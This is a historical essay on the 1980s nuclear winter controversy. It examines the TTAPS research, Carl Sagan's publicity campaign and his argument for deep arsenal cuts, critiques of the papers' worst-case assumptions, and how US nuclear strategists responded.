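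Comments on the draft led the group to make two changes, according to a letter that Michael MacCracken, the Livermore scientist, wrote to Martin in 1988. The group lowered its baseline war from 10,000 Mt to 5,000 Mt and corrected a factor-of-two error in the density of the smoke. The changes cancelled out, so the predicted effects of the baseline war stayed the same. The correction must therefore have made the smoke from a given war about twice as thick.

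The 5,000 Mt figure was easier to defend than the old baseline because it was close to the 5,742 Mt of the *Ambio* war, and Sagan could cite several other studies of wars between 5,000 and 7,000 Mt. A sceptic might still suspect that the group chose a new war to keep its old results, and MacCracken's letter neither supports nor rules that out. If the group had kept its old baseline and corrected only the smoke, its headline results would have been more alarming.

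The same correction helps to explain why the two *Science* papers featured different wars. According to MacCracken, the biologists had picked the largest case they considered plausible. After the adjustment, that case matched the 10,000 Mt war in the TTAPS paper, which was by then a severe case and no longer the baseline.

People later disputed how critical the meeting had been. In 1986 Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, claimed that TTAPS had sidestepped peer review, in which independent specialists check a paper before a journal accepts it. He reported that a Soviet scientist had told the group they were "playing with toys", and gave the physicist Kosta Tsipis as his source. The TTAPS authors defended their peer review and denied the story, writing that the only Soviet scientist present had been the climate modeller V. V. Aleksandrov, that the transcript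 contained no such remark, and that Tsipis denied it too.

Tsipis gave a third version in a memo of January 1987, which Martin obtained. He recalled that a Russian at a Cambridge meeting had objected to modelling the atmosphere as if the war would leave it undisturbed. The discussion was about the one-dimensional model, and Tsipis believed Seitz had wrongly applied the remark to three-dimensional models. Tsipis and Sagan had then agreed that Sagan should issue a simplified denial, because newspaper readers would not follow the distinction. Seitz told Martin that he had meant one-dimensional models all along.

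If Tsipis remembered correctly, someone told the group about the model's main weakness eight months before publication, and both sides later gave the public a less accurate account of it. Seitz also complained that Sagan would not release the transcript, which was a fair complaint because the group was citing it as evidence.

The meeting seems to have worked as a check on the calculations, because the draft changed. But it could do little to reduce the largest uncertainty, which was how much fuel a city holds and how much soot it would give off.

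### Choices that leaned toward the worst case

Martin, who studied the controversy as a mixture of science and politics, listed choices in the two papers that emphasised the worst case. He argued that technical assumptions, and the selection of results for abstracts and diagrams, pushed readers toward certain conclusions, but he did not accuse anyone of faking results.

Martin first criticized the choice of targets. He said the TTAPS group gave no detailed military reason for any of its war scenarios, and he found the 100-megaton case the most misleading. Readers tended to picture 100 bombs on 100 cities, but the group had modeled 1,000 bombs and chosen targets that would each burn well. Martin thought that any militarily realistic use of 100 megatons would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling. He added that nuclear winter would have looked more sensitive to targeting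 if the group's scenarios had covered a wider range of soot amounts.

The paper's figures support him. The 100 Mt attack burned twice as much inner-city land as the 5,000 Mt baseline. Sagan described the targets as the centres of 100 major cities in NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which works out at 250 square kilometres of dense centre per city. All of Paris within its official boundary covers about 105 square kilometres. Sagan nevertheless labelled the 100 Mt attack "nominal", his word for the most probable assumptions, although it assumed more smoke from a city centre than the baseline did.

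Martin also objected to the idea of a sharp threshold. Sagan had written that smoke would have only minor effects up to about 100 million tonnes and that the effects would grow rapidly above that amount. He called the threshold "very rough", but it became the basis of his case for cutting arsenals below it. Later researchers dropped or qualified the idea.

Simple arithmetic shows why they had doubts. If 225 million tonnes of smoke has an optical depth of 3, then 50 million tonnes lets through about 51 percent of a vertical beam, 100 million tonnes about 26 percent, and 200 million tonnes about 7 percent. The light fades smoothly, and the first tonnes of smoke remove more of it than the last. Temperature can respond more abruptly, because the ground cools faster once smoke shuts down convection. Even so, Sagan's dust-only war fits poorly with a sharp threshold. It raised at most 75 million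 tonnes of fine dust, less than his dust threshold of about 100 million, yet still cooled the land by about 10°C.

His third complaint concerned the land temperatures. TTAPS discussed the moderating effect of the oceans in its text, but its abstract and tables gave the extreme results for land, which most readers remembered. The biologists then applied the land results to the whole globe, although oceans cover about 70 percent of it.

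Martin was most critical of the claim about extinction. Ehrlich and his co-authors raised it in their summary and conclusion without discussing it in the body of the paper, and they never explained how the last people would die. They warned of ozone loss without mentioning that smaller warheads had made it less of a threat. They listed ways food could run out but not ways to stretch it, such as eating grain instead of feeding it to animals. Poor countries would lose food imports, but they could also grow food for themselves instead of crops for export. Martin offered Tasmania as a counterexample because it is an island in the Southern Hemisphere with a modest population, plenty of hydroelectric power and many sheep.

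Tasmania is a good test because extinction requires people to die out in every place like it. The biologists needed to show either that smoke would darken the far south for long enough to ruin several harvests or that some combination of stresses would kill the people there anyway, but they had shown neither.

Ehrlich and colleagues defended their focus on the severe war by arguing that decision-makers should be "fully apprised of the potential consequences" of the wars most likely to cause long-term effects. Martin thought this was central to the disagreement. The two papers aimed to show that a catastrophe was possible, while their critics wanted to know the most likely result and expected proof that nuclear winter would occur.

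The defence is partly sound. A government deciding how many weapons to keep, or whether to fire them, needs to know about a disaster it could not reverse, even an unlikely one. But it also needs some idea of how unlikely the disaster is, and neither paper provided one. The defence works for the biologists, who chose a war that TTAPS had openly called severe, but it is much weaker for the 100 Mt attack, which Sagan presented as a probable outcome of a small war on cities.

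Martin did not think these choices made the research worthless. Military priorities had shaped decades of weapons research more openly, he wrote, and the critics made convenient assumptions too, for example when they compared soot with volcanic dust. They also mostly looked for faults in the TTAPS model and had not built models of their own.

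## Sagan's public campaign and his case for smaller arsenals

Most Americans who heard about nuclear winter in 1983 heard about it from Carl Sagan, weeks before the TTAPS paper was published. His television series *Cosmos* had made him one of the best-known scientists in the country. Between October and December he presented the paper's results in a Sunday magazine, at a conference, on television and to the Senate. In *Foreign Affairs* he argued that the results meant the nuclear powers had to give up more than 90 percent of their strategic warheads.

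### From a Sunday supplement to Congress

Preparations for the campaign began in April 1983, the month of the closed meeting in Cambridge. The organisers of a public conference planned for the autumn hired a public relations agency, Porter & Novelli. Howard Maccabee (1985), a physician and civil defence advocate, gave a hostile account of the campaign in *Nuclear Winter: How Much Do We Really Know?* and cited the agency's chairman as saying that the campaign had cost $100,000. Martin puts publicity spending at many tens of thousands of dollars at least.

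Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, whose director was afraid of antagonising the Reagan administration. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, Pollack telephoned Sagan, who talked the director out of his objections. David Grinspoon, a planetary scientist who knew all five authors, thought that Sagan had contributed little to the calculations but that the group needed his fame to get through the controversy they expected.

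*Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the country, ran Sagan's article on 30 October. The cover showed a globe half in grey shadow and dotted with snow, under the question "Would nuclear war be the end of the world?" Smithsonian magazine says that more than 10 million Americans received the issue, Martin gives a circulation of 30 million, and the Independent Institute reports that *Parade* claimed 50 million readers. These figures may differ partly because several people can read one copy.

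Sagan was less guarded in *Parade* than in his writing for specialists. He told readers that inland temperatures would stay below freezing for months "even for a summer war", though the TTAPS model did not represent seasons. He called the threshold for nuclear winter "very low" without adding, as he did in *Foreign Affairs*, that it was also very rough. The biologists wrote in *Science* that nobody could exclude human extinction, but Sagan called it "a real possibility". He did concede that the group might have left something out and that the effects might be milder than calculated.

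The conference opened in Washington the next day, which was Halloween. Fellman recalls in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* that Sagan told the audience he wished he had only a ghost story for them. About 600 scientists and environmentalists attended, according to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*. Four Soviet scientists, speaking by satellite from Moscow, said they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions. Edward Teller called the projections "premature", and his associates at Livermore thought they might be two or three times too severe. The coordinator of the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which wanted both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, was delighted to have a study that nobody could dismiss as activists' rhetoric.

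Sagan reached his largest audiences through television. In November ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, and he joined the panel discussion that followed. Knoblauch (2014), reviewing a history of nuclear winter, estimates that Sagan warned tens of millions of people that night. Sagan also toured college campuses with a presentation on the subject.

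On 8 December Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield, who had sponsored a nuclear freeze resolution, held a forum with Sagan, Ehrlich and a Soviet delegation. Kennedy summed up by calling the world's arsenals a doomsday machine that people now had to dismantle, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.–Soviet Forum on Nuclear Winter* (1984). The two *Science* papers came out on 23 December, 54 days after the *Parade* article. Sagan's essay in the winter issue of *Foreign Affairs* still listed them as in press. The following September he and Teller testified at a hearing that the House Committee on Science and Technology published as *Climatic, biological, and strategic effects of nuclear war* (1984).

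### From a climatic threshold to deep cuts

Sagan began his argument in *Foreign Affairs* with the claim that an attack above a certain size would cause severe cooling. He put this threshold at a few hundred explosions over cities, or 2,000 to 3,000 high-yield ground explosions at targets such as missile silos. For the rest of the essay he used a single range of 500 to 2,000 warheads. Sagan wrote that because the true figure was uncertain, a prudent government should assume it was below 500.

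The superpowers were far above the threshold. Together they had about 18,000 strategic warheads, meant for the enemy's homeland, and close to 50,000 nuclear weapons of all types. By Sagan's count, the United States had crossed the threshold around 1953 and the Soviet Union around 1966, and no leader on either side had known.

He then applied the threshold to a first strike. The United States had about 1,050 land-based strategic missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, and each side also had several dozen bomber bases, command posts and submarine ports. An attacker would need two or three warheads per target to be confident of destroying it, or at least 2,200 warheads and perhaps 4,500 in total. An attack of that size would be near the threshold or well over it. Winds might carry the cold and dark to the attacker's country after about ten days, so a first strike could amount to national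 suicide even if the victim never fired back.

If the victim did fire back, the outcome would be worse. Sagan expected 10 to 40 percent of the silos to survive a first strike, along with most submarines at sea and bombers in the air. Ten percent of a 5,000-warhead arsenal is 500 warheads, and he thought these alone could set off the catastrophe if they were used on cities.

Sagan accepted that the prospect of nuclear winter had made a first strike less likely, but he did not trust every future leader, computer and chain of command to be reliable for as long as the weapons existed. He wanted arsenals cut by more than 90 percent, so that no accident, miscalculation or madness could cause a nuclear winter. He argued that about a thousand warheads would still deter an attack, since governments in the 1950s and 1960s had described arsenals of roughly that size as ample.

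He also compared how quickly different proposals would shrink the arsenals. A freeze would stop the growth in weapons and might lead to annual cuts. Under a plan called "build-down", each side would retire more warheads than it deployed, but at the pace then under discussion the total would not fall below the threshold until about 2020. Sagan thought this too slow. He preferred the "deep cuts" advocated by the former diplomat George Kennan and the retired admiral Noel Gayler, who wanted to halve the arsenals quickly and burn the bombs' fission triggers as fuel in power stations. If the cuts continued, the total could drop below the threshold by 2000. After the Cold War, Sagan and Turco (1993) still called for massive reductions in *Nuclear winter in the post-Cold War era*.

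### The alternatives he rejected

Sagan considered several ways of avoiding nuclear winter without deep cuts in arsenals and found them all inadequate. A leading American strategist had suggested a treaty that would ban warheads above 300 or 400 kilotons and forbid the targeting of cities. The limit on yield would help the ozone layer, but smaller bombs would still burn cities. The ban on targeting cities would address the smoke directly, but Sagan objected that nobody could enforce it, since a missile crew could restore the old coordinates an hour after the inspectors had left. He thought a symbolic promise not to target cities might still have some merit.

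More accurate missiles offered a technical way to avoid nuclear winter. A one-kiloton warhead that burrowed two or three metres into the ground before exploding would dig a crater about 60 metres across. It could destroy a silo while raising little dust and lighting few fires, so even several thousand such explosions might not bring on a nuclear winter. Sagan objected that these warheads would let an attacker strike first without ruining its own climate, and that a rival would take their deployment as preparation for an attack. He was willing to consider them only after both sides had reduced their larger warheads below the threshold for nuclear winter.

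President Reagan had proposed a missile defence in March 1983, which critics soon called "Star Wars". Optimists expected 5 to 30 percent of attacking missiles to get through, but Sagan wrote that most competent estimates ran from 50 to 99 percent. Even 5 percent of 18,000 warheads would be 900, which is within his threshold range for nuclear winter. The easiest defences to build would intercept warheads close to the ground. An enemy could set the warheads to explode when hit, and those explosions might start fires. Shelters would not help countries that had no part in the war.

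In the short term he favoured more modest steps, including replacing multiple-warhead missiles with single-warhead ones, retiring old high-yield weapons and ratifying SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting strategic arms.

### Can a threshold be stated in warheads?

In the TTAPS model, warheads affect the climate only through what they burn and the dust they raise, so a threshold set in number of warheads requires an assumption about how much each one burns. Sagan put the smoke threshold at about 100 million tonnes. Dividing that by the smoke per warhead in each of his group's cases gives very different warhead thresholds.

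| Assumption | Smoke per warhead (tonnes) | Warheads needed for 100 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Mt attack on city centres, fuel and smoke figures from *Science* | 130,000 | about 770 |
| Same attack, figures from *Foreign Affairs* | 83,000 | about 1,200 |
| Same attack, baseline figures for inner cities | 28,000 | about 3,600 |
| Baseline war, averaged over all 10,400 explosions | 22,000 | about 4,600 |

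The first three rows have the same bombs and 25,000 square kilometres of burning city. They differ only in how much smoke each square metre gives off, which changes the threshold by a factor of nearly five. With the figures printed in *Foreign Affairs*, the 100 Mt attack would produce about 83 million tonnes of smoke and fall short of the threshold it was supposed to exceed.

Sagan could reply that his range applied to the weapons then deployed. A typical warhead of 500 kilotons would burn more ground than each of the 100-kiloton bombs in that attack, so fewer might be enough, provided the extra ground was also built up. But a thousand warheads exploded over desert would produce almost no smoke, whatever their yield.

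The first-strike argument has a similar weakness. At the group's usual rate of dust per megaton, an attack on silos with 2,200 to 4,500 half-megaton ground bursts would raise roughly 28 to 56 million tons, at most about half of Sagan's dust threshold. Judging by the cooling in his dust-only war, that much dust could still spoil a harvest, but the attack would be suicidal only if it also started large fires. Sagan argued that it would, because many military targets, especially in Europe and Asia, were near forests or towns. He conceded that farmland and brush surrounded many of the silos, particularly in the United States, so his evidence was weakest for an attack on silos, the kind he most hoped to discourage.

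His target for disarmament is also hard to reconcile with his own results. Time reported that he wanted to bring the two superpowers' total below 1,000 warheads, which he regarded as the most the world could survive. Yet in the model, the 100 Mt attack used 1,000 warheads and froze the northern continents. The advice to stay below 500 was more consistent with these results, but 500 such warheads on city centres would still make about 65 million tonnes of smoke, enough to block more than half of a vertical beam of sunlight.

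Ehrlich was more candid about the threshold at the December forum. He said that cutting to 5,000 weapons would not be enough because that was still far above the threshold, but he also said that scientists did not know exactly where it was.

Warheads were still the practical thing to count, because each side could monitor the other's missiles by satellite but could not see where they were aimed or measure how much would burn. The number of warheads also limits how many cities can burn, so a smaller arsenal makes the worst case less severe. This is a good argument for reductions, but it does not establish a safe number of warheads, which Sagan needed to justify stopping at a particular level.

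### The people who would never be born

In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan made a moral argument about extinction before turning to strategy. Some people had reasoned that a war that killed everyone would be only about ten times as bad as one that killed several hundred million. He answered that they had left out everyone who would have lived later. If the population stayed at about 5 billion, people lived about 100 years and humanity lasted ten million years, a typical span for a successful species, 500 trillion people would be yet to come. By that count, the stakes were a million times greater in a war that caused extinction than in one that killed hundreds of millions. He added that extinction would destroy culture and science and make the efforts of all our ancestors pointless.

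Sagan's multiplication depends on the disputed premise that a person never being born is a loss comparable to a death. It also leaves out probability. On his figures, one chance in a million of extinction would matter as much as the certain death of 500 million people, so anyone who accepts the premise has reason to worry about even a very unlikely extinction. But neither he nor the biologists could say whether the chance was one in ten, one in a million or smaller.

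Similar reasoning later became central to writing on existential risk, the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because only the second war ends human history. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom made a calculation much like Sagan's but assumed a longer future. He calculated that if a billion people lived on Earth at any time for a billion years, there would be ten thousand trillion lives, twenty times Sagan's figure.

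### Scientists as advocates

Many critics objected that Sagan's team publicized its conclusions before publishing the research. Maccabee wrote that a paid publicity campaign at that stage was more in keeping with stock-market manipulation than with honest inquiry. Powell writes in a University of Chicago master's thesis that the team avoided the normal channels of scientific review and put publicity first. Powell's claim goes too far, because the team had corrected its draft after other scientists commented on it. The complaint about timing is stronger, because for almost eight weeks reporters and senators discussed the conclusions while most scientists had no published calculation to check.

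The speakers' certainty did more damage. Ehrlich told the Washington conference that there was "simply no question" about the long-term effects and no need to wait for more research. Sagan was sometimes more careful. "Maybe we've all made some serious mistake in the calculations," he said that October, in remarks quoted by The World (2016), but he would not want to bet his life on it. But when the National Research Council published its own study in December 1984, he presented it as an endorsement. Jonathan Katz, a physicist on the study panel, wrote to the *New York Times* that the panel had stressed very large uncertainties and that the problem needed more research, not "partisans claiming that it is settled".

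Other critics disliked the mixing of findings with recommendations. The conference organisers had tried to prevent this by leaving strategy and politics off the programme, which they thought would distract from the science. But during questions, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked whether a successful first strike would be suicide for the attacker. Sagan said that this was a policy matter, but answered that there was an excellent chance that "Nation A" would have killed itself by attacking "Nation B".

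Martin thought the rule served the scientists' interests, since they had more authority as neutral experts than as newcomers to strategy. He also pointed out that no policy follows from the climate results alone. Sagan's demand for deep cuts rested on the further premise that nobody can trust leaders and machines with such weapons indefinitely. Someone who believed that nuclear weapons had kept the peace in Europe since 1945 could accept every temperature prediction in the TTAPS paper and still want to keep the weapons.

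Russell Seitz went further and argued in 1986 that politics had driven the research from the start. The TTAPS group replied by attacking his credentials. Turco called him a stock investment consultant who had never been principal author of a peer-reviewed scientific paper, and Martin found that both statements were apparently wrong. The group would have done better to admit that fear of nuclear war had drawn some of them to the subject. Their motives had no bearing on whether the calculations were right, and Seitz had motives too, since he favoured American military strength.

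Sagan argued that caution was a reason to speak out early. Scientists normally avoid announcing a danger until the evidence is strong, but he asked in *Parade* whether it was cautious, with billions of lives at stake, to assume that things would turn out better than calculated. He cited the American Bravo test of 1954, which had about twice the expected yield. The wind shifted, fallout came down on Rongelap, an atoll more than 200 kilometres away, and most of the children there later developed thyroid disorders. Scientists had also failed to foresee that nuclear explosions could damage ozone and distant satellites. He therefore expected any further surprises to be bad.

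This is a good reason to take an uncertain danger seriously, but it cannot show that a particular estimate is too low. Sagan's list also included only surprises that had made nuclear weapons look worse. He did not mention that the threat to ozone had shrunk by then.

His other reasons were specific to nuclear war. Nobody could test the theory by experiment, "at least not more than once", so a government that waited for proof would wait forever. Sagan wrote that officials might also be reluctant to investigate, because the finding could seem a rebuke to everyone who had helped build the arsenals. Finally, telling the world could make war less likely, since nuclear winter could discourage a first strike only if leaders knew about it. Sagan compared it to the Doomsday Machine imagined by the strategist Herman Kahn, a device that is useless if the enemy has never heard of it.

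These reasons justify Sagan's decision to go public and make recommendations, which politicians would have demanded from him anyway, but he used the threshold, the least secure number in the essay, with more confidence than they justify. The campaign damaged his reputation somewhat. The columnist William F. Buckley Jr. mocked him as arrogant, and many scientists resented his use of his fame. Knoblauch agrees with an earlier historian that two of Sagan's biographers passed over the affair as an embarrassing misadventure.

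## How nuclear strategists answered, 1984–1986

Sagan had discussed his *Foreign Affairs* essay with some of the people most likely to disagree with it. He thanked 34 people for conversations or comments, including Edward Teller, the retired general Brent Scowcroft and Albert Wohlstetter, who had made his name at RAND in the 1950s by arguing that deterrence requires forces able to survive a surprise attack.

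The strategists who replied over the next two years wrote less about smoke than about what a government should do if the TTAPS results were, or might be, right. In the RAND paper *Nuclear winter: implications for U.S. and Soviet nuclear strategy*, Romero (1984) set aside the question of whether the science was valid. That November the journalist Thomas Powers wrote about the subject in *The Atlantic*, in "Nuclear Winter and Nuclear Strategy". J. J. Gertler's RAND paper appeared in January 1985, and Weinberger's report to Congress in March. In June the consulting firm Palomar finished a 73-page study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, *Implications of the nuclear winter thesis*. The study was not official policy, and the *Los Angeles Times* made its findings public in "Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter". Wohlstetter published his reply, "Between an Unfree World and None", in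 *Foreign Affairs* that summer. The title refers to the two outcomes he wanted to avoid, surrender and annihilation.

The same finding led these writers and their opponents to opposite policies. Rueter and Kalil (1991), in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, found that hawks used it to argue for limited nuclear options, new weapons and missile defence, while doves used it to argue for arms control, disarmament or mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters attack simply by being able to destroy the other in return. The two camps disagreed less about the climate than about whether a nuclear war could stay small, what technology could do and how far to trust leaders.

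### A war that was already unacceptable

Many officials thought that nuclear winter made no practical difference. A war between the superpowers would kill hundreds of millions of people through blast, fire and fallout, and a leader willing to accept that was unlikely to be deterred by the prospect of cold as well. Weinberger gave an official version of this view. He wrote that several earlier alarms about global effects had led to the conclusion that American policy was sound even if the effect was severe, because the policy was to prevent war by keeping a strong deterrent. Palomar argued more narrowly that if only a very large war could cause a nuclear winter, the prospect might matter little to planners, because such a war would do so much immediate damage.

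Sagan (1986), in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*, replied that Americans and Russians might have expected to die anyway, but people in other countries had not. He cited figures from SCOPE, the international scientific committee, which estimated that the Earth could feed only about a tenth of its population if every country had to live on its own farming, without fuel, fertiliser, pesticides or seed from abroad, and about 50 million people if they had to live by hunting and gathering. SCOPE did not predict either outcome. Resources for the Future's *Thoughts on Nuclear Winter* makes a similar point about China and India, whose governments may have imagined that a nuclear war would ruin only the industrial countries. Gertler (1985), in *Some policy implications of nuclear winter*, added that the countries of the Southern Hemisphere would become the world's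 main food suppliers after a war, and he thought American policy should take this into account beforehand.

Scouras, Ice and Proper (2023), in *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk*, call the "already horrific" argument illogical, since it matters greatly whether a war kills hundreds of millions of people or billions. They also concede that the argument can be self-fulfilling, because the extra deaths have no effect on deterrence if nuclear war planners believe they have none.

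That concession covers leaders contemplating an all-out war, but not the smaller wars for which the Reagan administration was preparing options. A government that plans for limited nuclear war does not regard every nuclear war as equally unacceptable, and a nuclear winter could turn some of those limited wars into a catastrophe for the side that started them. The reverse of Palomar's condition also holds, so the finding matters a great deal to planners if a fairly small war could cause severe cooling.

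The claim that nothing had changed was wrong for civil defence. American plans were to move people from cities to the countryside and look after them for a few days or weeks. Palomar warned that survivors might need shelter, food, fuel and fresh water for months, in the cold and dark, and that evacuation might not improve their long-term chances. A spokesman for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which ran civil defence, admitted that the agency "has not gone into the long-range implications". According to Weinberger, the agency considered it impractical to change its policies until scientists knew more. That was a fair reason not to start building shelters, but more than a year after the TTAPS paper, the agency should have done the planning.

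### Who would hold back

Other strategists accepted that nuclear winter mattered but disagreed about whether it strengthened or weakened deterrence. If a large attack would ruin the attacker's own harvests, each superpower has a reason not to strike first even if it expects no retaliation. Strategists call this self-deterrence, and climate scientists later coined the phrase "self-assured destruction" for the danger behind it. Palomar applied the idea to the Soviet SS-18, a ten-warhead missile that American planners particularly feared. The threat of a strike with these missiles might no longer be credible in a crisis, because both sides would know that it could cause a nuclear winter.

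Some people concluded that the United States could now worry less about its own deterrent. Weinberger strongly disagreed. He wrote that nobody could be confident Soviet leaders would expect severe cooling from every kind of attack the United States had to deter. He was right, because an attack might be too small to cool the climate much, or the people ordering it might not believe the theory.

The opposing argument is that the same fear gives the victim's government a reason not to fire back, if doing so would bring cold and famine to its own country. An aggressor who knows this has less to fear.

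The problem was worst in Europe, where the United States had promised to use nuclear weapons if necessary to stop a Soviet invasion, even a conventional one. Europeans had long wondered whether an American president would risk New York to save Hamburg. Gertler thought nuclear winter gave them another reason for doubt, because nuclear explosions in Europe could now harm the United States through the climate. He also thought that calling weapons "tactical" or "theater", meaning intended for a battlefield or a single region, would lose its meaning. Palomar similarly concluded that limited nuclear options in general might lose their credibility if the resulting cold could destroy the country that used them, even if no weapon exploded there.

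An aggressor might also exploit the threshold. Suppose that a nuclear winter begins at 1,000 explosions and both sides know it. If the aggressor uses 700 warheads and stops, the victim can either answer with fewer than 300 and suffer more damage than it inflicts, or answer in full and freeze both countries. Palomar was concerned about one such attack, against the enemy's command centres. Destroying these would take far fewer warheads than destroying the enemy's missiles, and would therefore be less likely to raise a great cloud of smoke and dust. Fear of nuclear winter could make this "decapitating" attack more attractive.

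The example works only if both sides know the threshold, and in reality nobody did. Sagan put it roughly between 500 and 2,000 warheads, so an aggressor who aimed to stay just below it would be risking its own harvests on an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of four. A small attack would also leave most of the victim's missiles intact, so the victim could choose a small reply. The attack on command centres is the more serious worry, because it might leave nobody able to decide how to reply.

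Threats of retaliation were already close to suicidal before anyone had heard of nuclear winter, since the other side could fire again. The economist Thomas Schelling had explained in 1960 that they could still work, because an aggressor may hold back if a fight would create a real risk of disaster that neither government fully controls. Nuclear winter makes a deliberate decision to retaliate less believable, but it leaves that risk in place and makes the possible disaster worse.

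The larger the first attack, the less nuclear winter weakens a threat to retaliate. After a very large attack, smoke would already block most of the sunlight. Retaliating would add comparatively little to the damage, so the victim would have almost no climatic reason to hold back. After a small attack, retaliating might ruin the harvest. So if leaders believe in nuclear winter, it should strengthen deterrence of a massive first strike and weaken deterrence of small nuclear attacks and conventional invasions. NATO had more to lose from this than the Warsaw Pact, because it relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons first to offset what it saw as Soviet superiority in tanks and troops.

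### Smaller warheads and missile defence

Strategists who wanted to keep nuclear threats credible looked for weapons that would not cool the climate. Romero suggested that low-yield warheads that burrow into the earth could eventually allow a nuclear war without a nuclear winter. Until then, he expected both sides to fight in much smaller stages, which would make a war longer, and to stop assigning their reserve forces to attack cities. Gertler expected more reliance on advanced conventional weapons and on neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation and produce less blast and heat for their size. Palomar thought small missiles with a single low-yield warhead might be more useful than the new ten-warhead American MX.

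Weinberger argued that American policy was already moving this way. Over about twenty years the United States had cut the number of its nuclear weapons by some 30 percent and their total yield by nearly a factor of four, mainly because more accurate missiles need less explosive power. Further programmes would bring manoeuvrable warheads, earth penetrators and perhaps non-nuclear replacements for some strategic weapons. A freeze, he wrote, would halt this progress and leave the country with older and dirtier weapons, so his argument made the possibility of climatic effects a reason to build new weapons faster.

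Total yield, however, is a poor guide to how much smoke a war would produce, as the TTAPS group's scenario of a 100 Mt attack on city centres had suggested. The location of the strikes matters most. Weinberger wrote that the United States did not target the Soviet population and considered threats to do so immoral and ineffective. But he also wrote that deterrence required putting at risk the military, political and economic assets that Soviet leaders valued most. Many of those were in cities, which could burn even if the cities themselves were not targets. Rueter and Kalil noted in 1991 that the Pentagon was still seeking large weapons such as the MX and that its plans still called for attacks on cities.

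The technical fixes had drawbacks too. Exploding a warhead closer to the ground would set fire to a smaller area, but Weinberger pointed out that the extra fallout might do more harm than the reduction in smoke would prevent. Sagan had already objected that a rival would see burrowing weapons as preparation for a first strike. New American weapons also could not prevent the fires lit by Soviet ones. Scouras and colleagues make the general point that no major nuclear power can rule out a nuclear winter on its own, since any of the others could cause one by itself.

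Even clean, accurate weapons would spare the climate only if the war stayed limited, which Wohlstetter believed was possible. In a letter to The New York Review of Books replying to the historian Theodore Draper, he argued that after a limited Soviet attack and a similar American response, both sides would still have the strongest incentives to stop well short of mutual annihilation. Draper had assumed that the losing side would escalate, and Wohlstetter asked why it would if escalation meant suicide. Nuclear winter strengthens his argument, since it gives both sides another reason to stop.

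Leaders might have a reason to stop a nuclear war and still be unable to do so. Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, had examined the command systems and doubted that leaders could control a nuclear war once it had begun. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* presents both views and concludes that the argument "cannot be settled". Palomar warned that thick smoke clouds in the upper atmosphere could prevent each side from seeing what it had destroyed, and so complicate efforts to end the war. A plan to avoid nuclear winter by fighting carefully would therefore depend on information that smoke from the first fires might hide.

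Weinberger's other remedy was Reagan's missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He argued mainly that it would deter an attack, because an attacker who could not predict which warheads would get through could not count on success. He also claimed that even a single layer of defence might protect the climate better than any cut in weapons the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon. He conceded that such cuts would do little to reduce the consequences of a war in which both sides used most of their weapons.

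The administration had proposed to limit each side to 5,000 warheads on ballistic missiles, a cut of about a third, which implies that each had about 7,500. A shield that stopped half of the 7,500 Soviet warheads would let 3,750 through, fewer than the 5,000 that the Soviet Union would keep after the cut. By this rough count, based on his own figures, Weinberger was right. But a treaty would also reduce the number of American warheads, which an American shield would not stop.

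| Case | Soviet warheads that explode | American warheads that explode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut and no shield | 7,500 | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| Both sides cut to 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| American shield stops half | 3,750 | 7,500 | 11,250 |
| American shield stops two-thirds | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |

If both sides fired everything at similar targets, the shield would have to stop two-thirds of the Soviet warheads just to match the treaty. The smoke from burning Soviet cities would cool the United States too. Every total in the table is at least five times the top of Sagan's rough range for the threshold, so neither the shield nor the treaty would have prevented a nuclear winter if that range was right.

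In 1985, Sagan repeated that even a small leak in the shield would let through enough warheads to devastate the climate. Palomar was undecided. Interception could make a nuclear winter less likely by preventing explosions, but the country behind the shield might launch a massive retaliation that caused one anyway. Smoke and dust could also interfere with the optical sensors the defence would need to find its targets.

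Critics added that the Soviet Union would build more missiles to overwhelm a shield. Weinberger answered that the Soviets had increased their weapons fourfold since 1972, when the two countries agreed by treaty not to build nationwide missile defences. This showed that leaving America undefended had not stopped the Soviet build-up, but not that a defence would have stopped it.

### What Soviet leaders believed

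Nuclear winter can deter only people who believe in it. Weinberger wrote that Soviet leaders' view of the danger was very important, especially if it differed from the American view, but he doubted that anyone could find out what it was. Nobody could be sure in peacetime what they believed, or know before a crisis how that belief would affect them in one. American intelligence analysts had tried to work out Moscow's view in *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), relying mostly on foreign scientists and diplomats, but also on media reports and one defector. *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (Goure, 1985), a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, treated the subject mainly as an opportunity for Soviet propaganda.

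Scouras and colleagues also reason that if only one side fears nuclear winter, that side is at a disadvantage, because it will be slower to carry out its threats and readier to back down in a crisis. Each government therefore gains if only its rival is afraid. They think this is a largely unspoken reason why American strategy has ignored the subject. Official doubts are therefore weak evidence about the science, because a government that privately took nuclear winter seriously would still have a motive to sound unconcerned.

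Gertler drew the opposite lesson and wanted both superpowers to recognise the danger and account for it in their policies. If both were afraid, neither would have an advantage in a crisis and both would have a reason for caution. Weinberger agreed that all the nuclear powers should have a common understanding, but he blamed Soviet behaviour for the lack of one.

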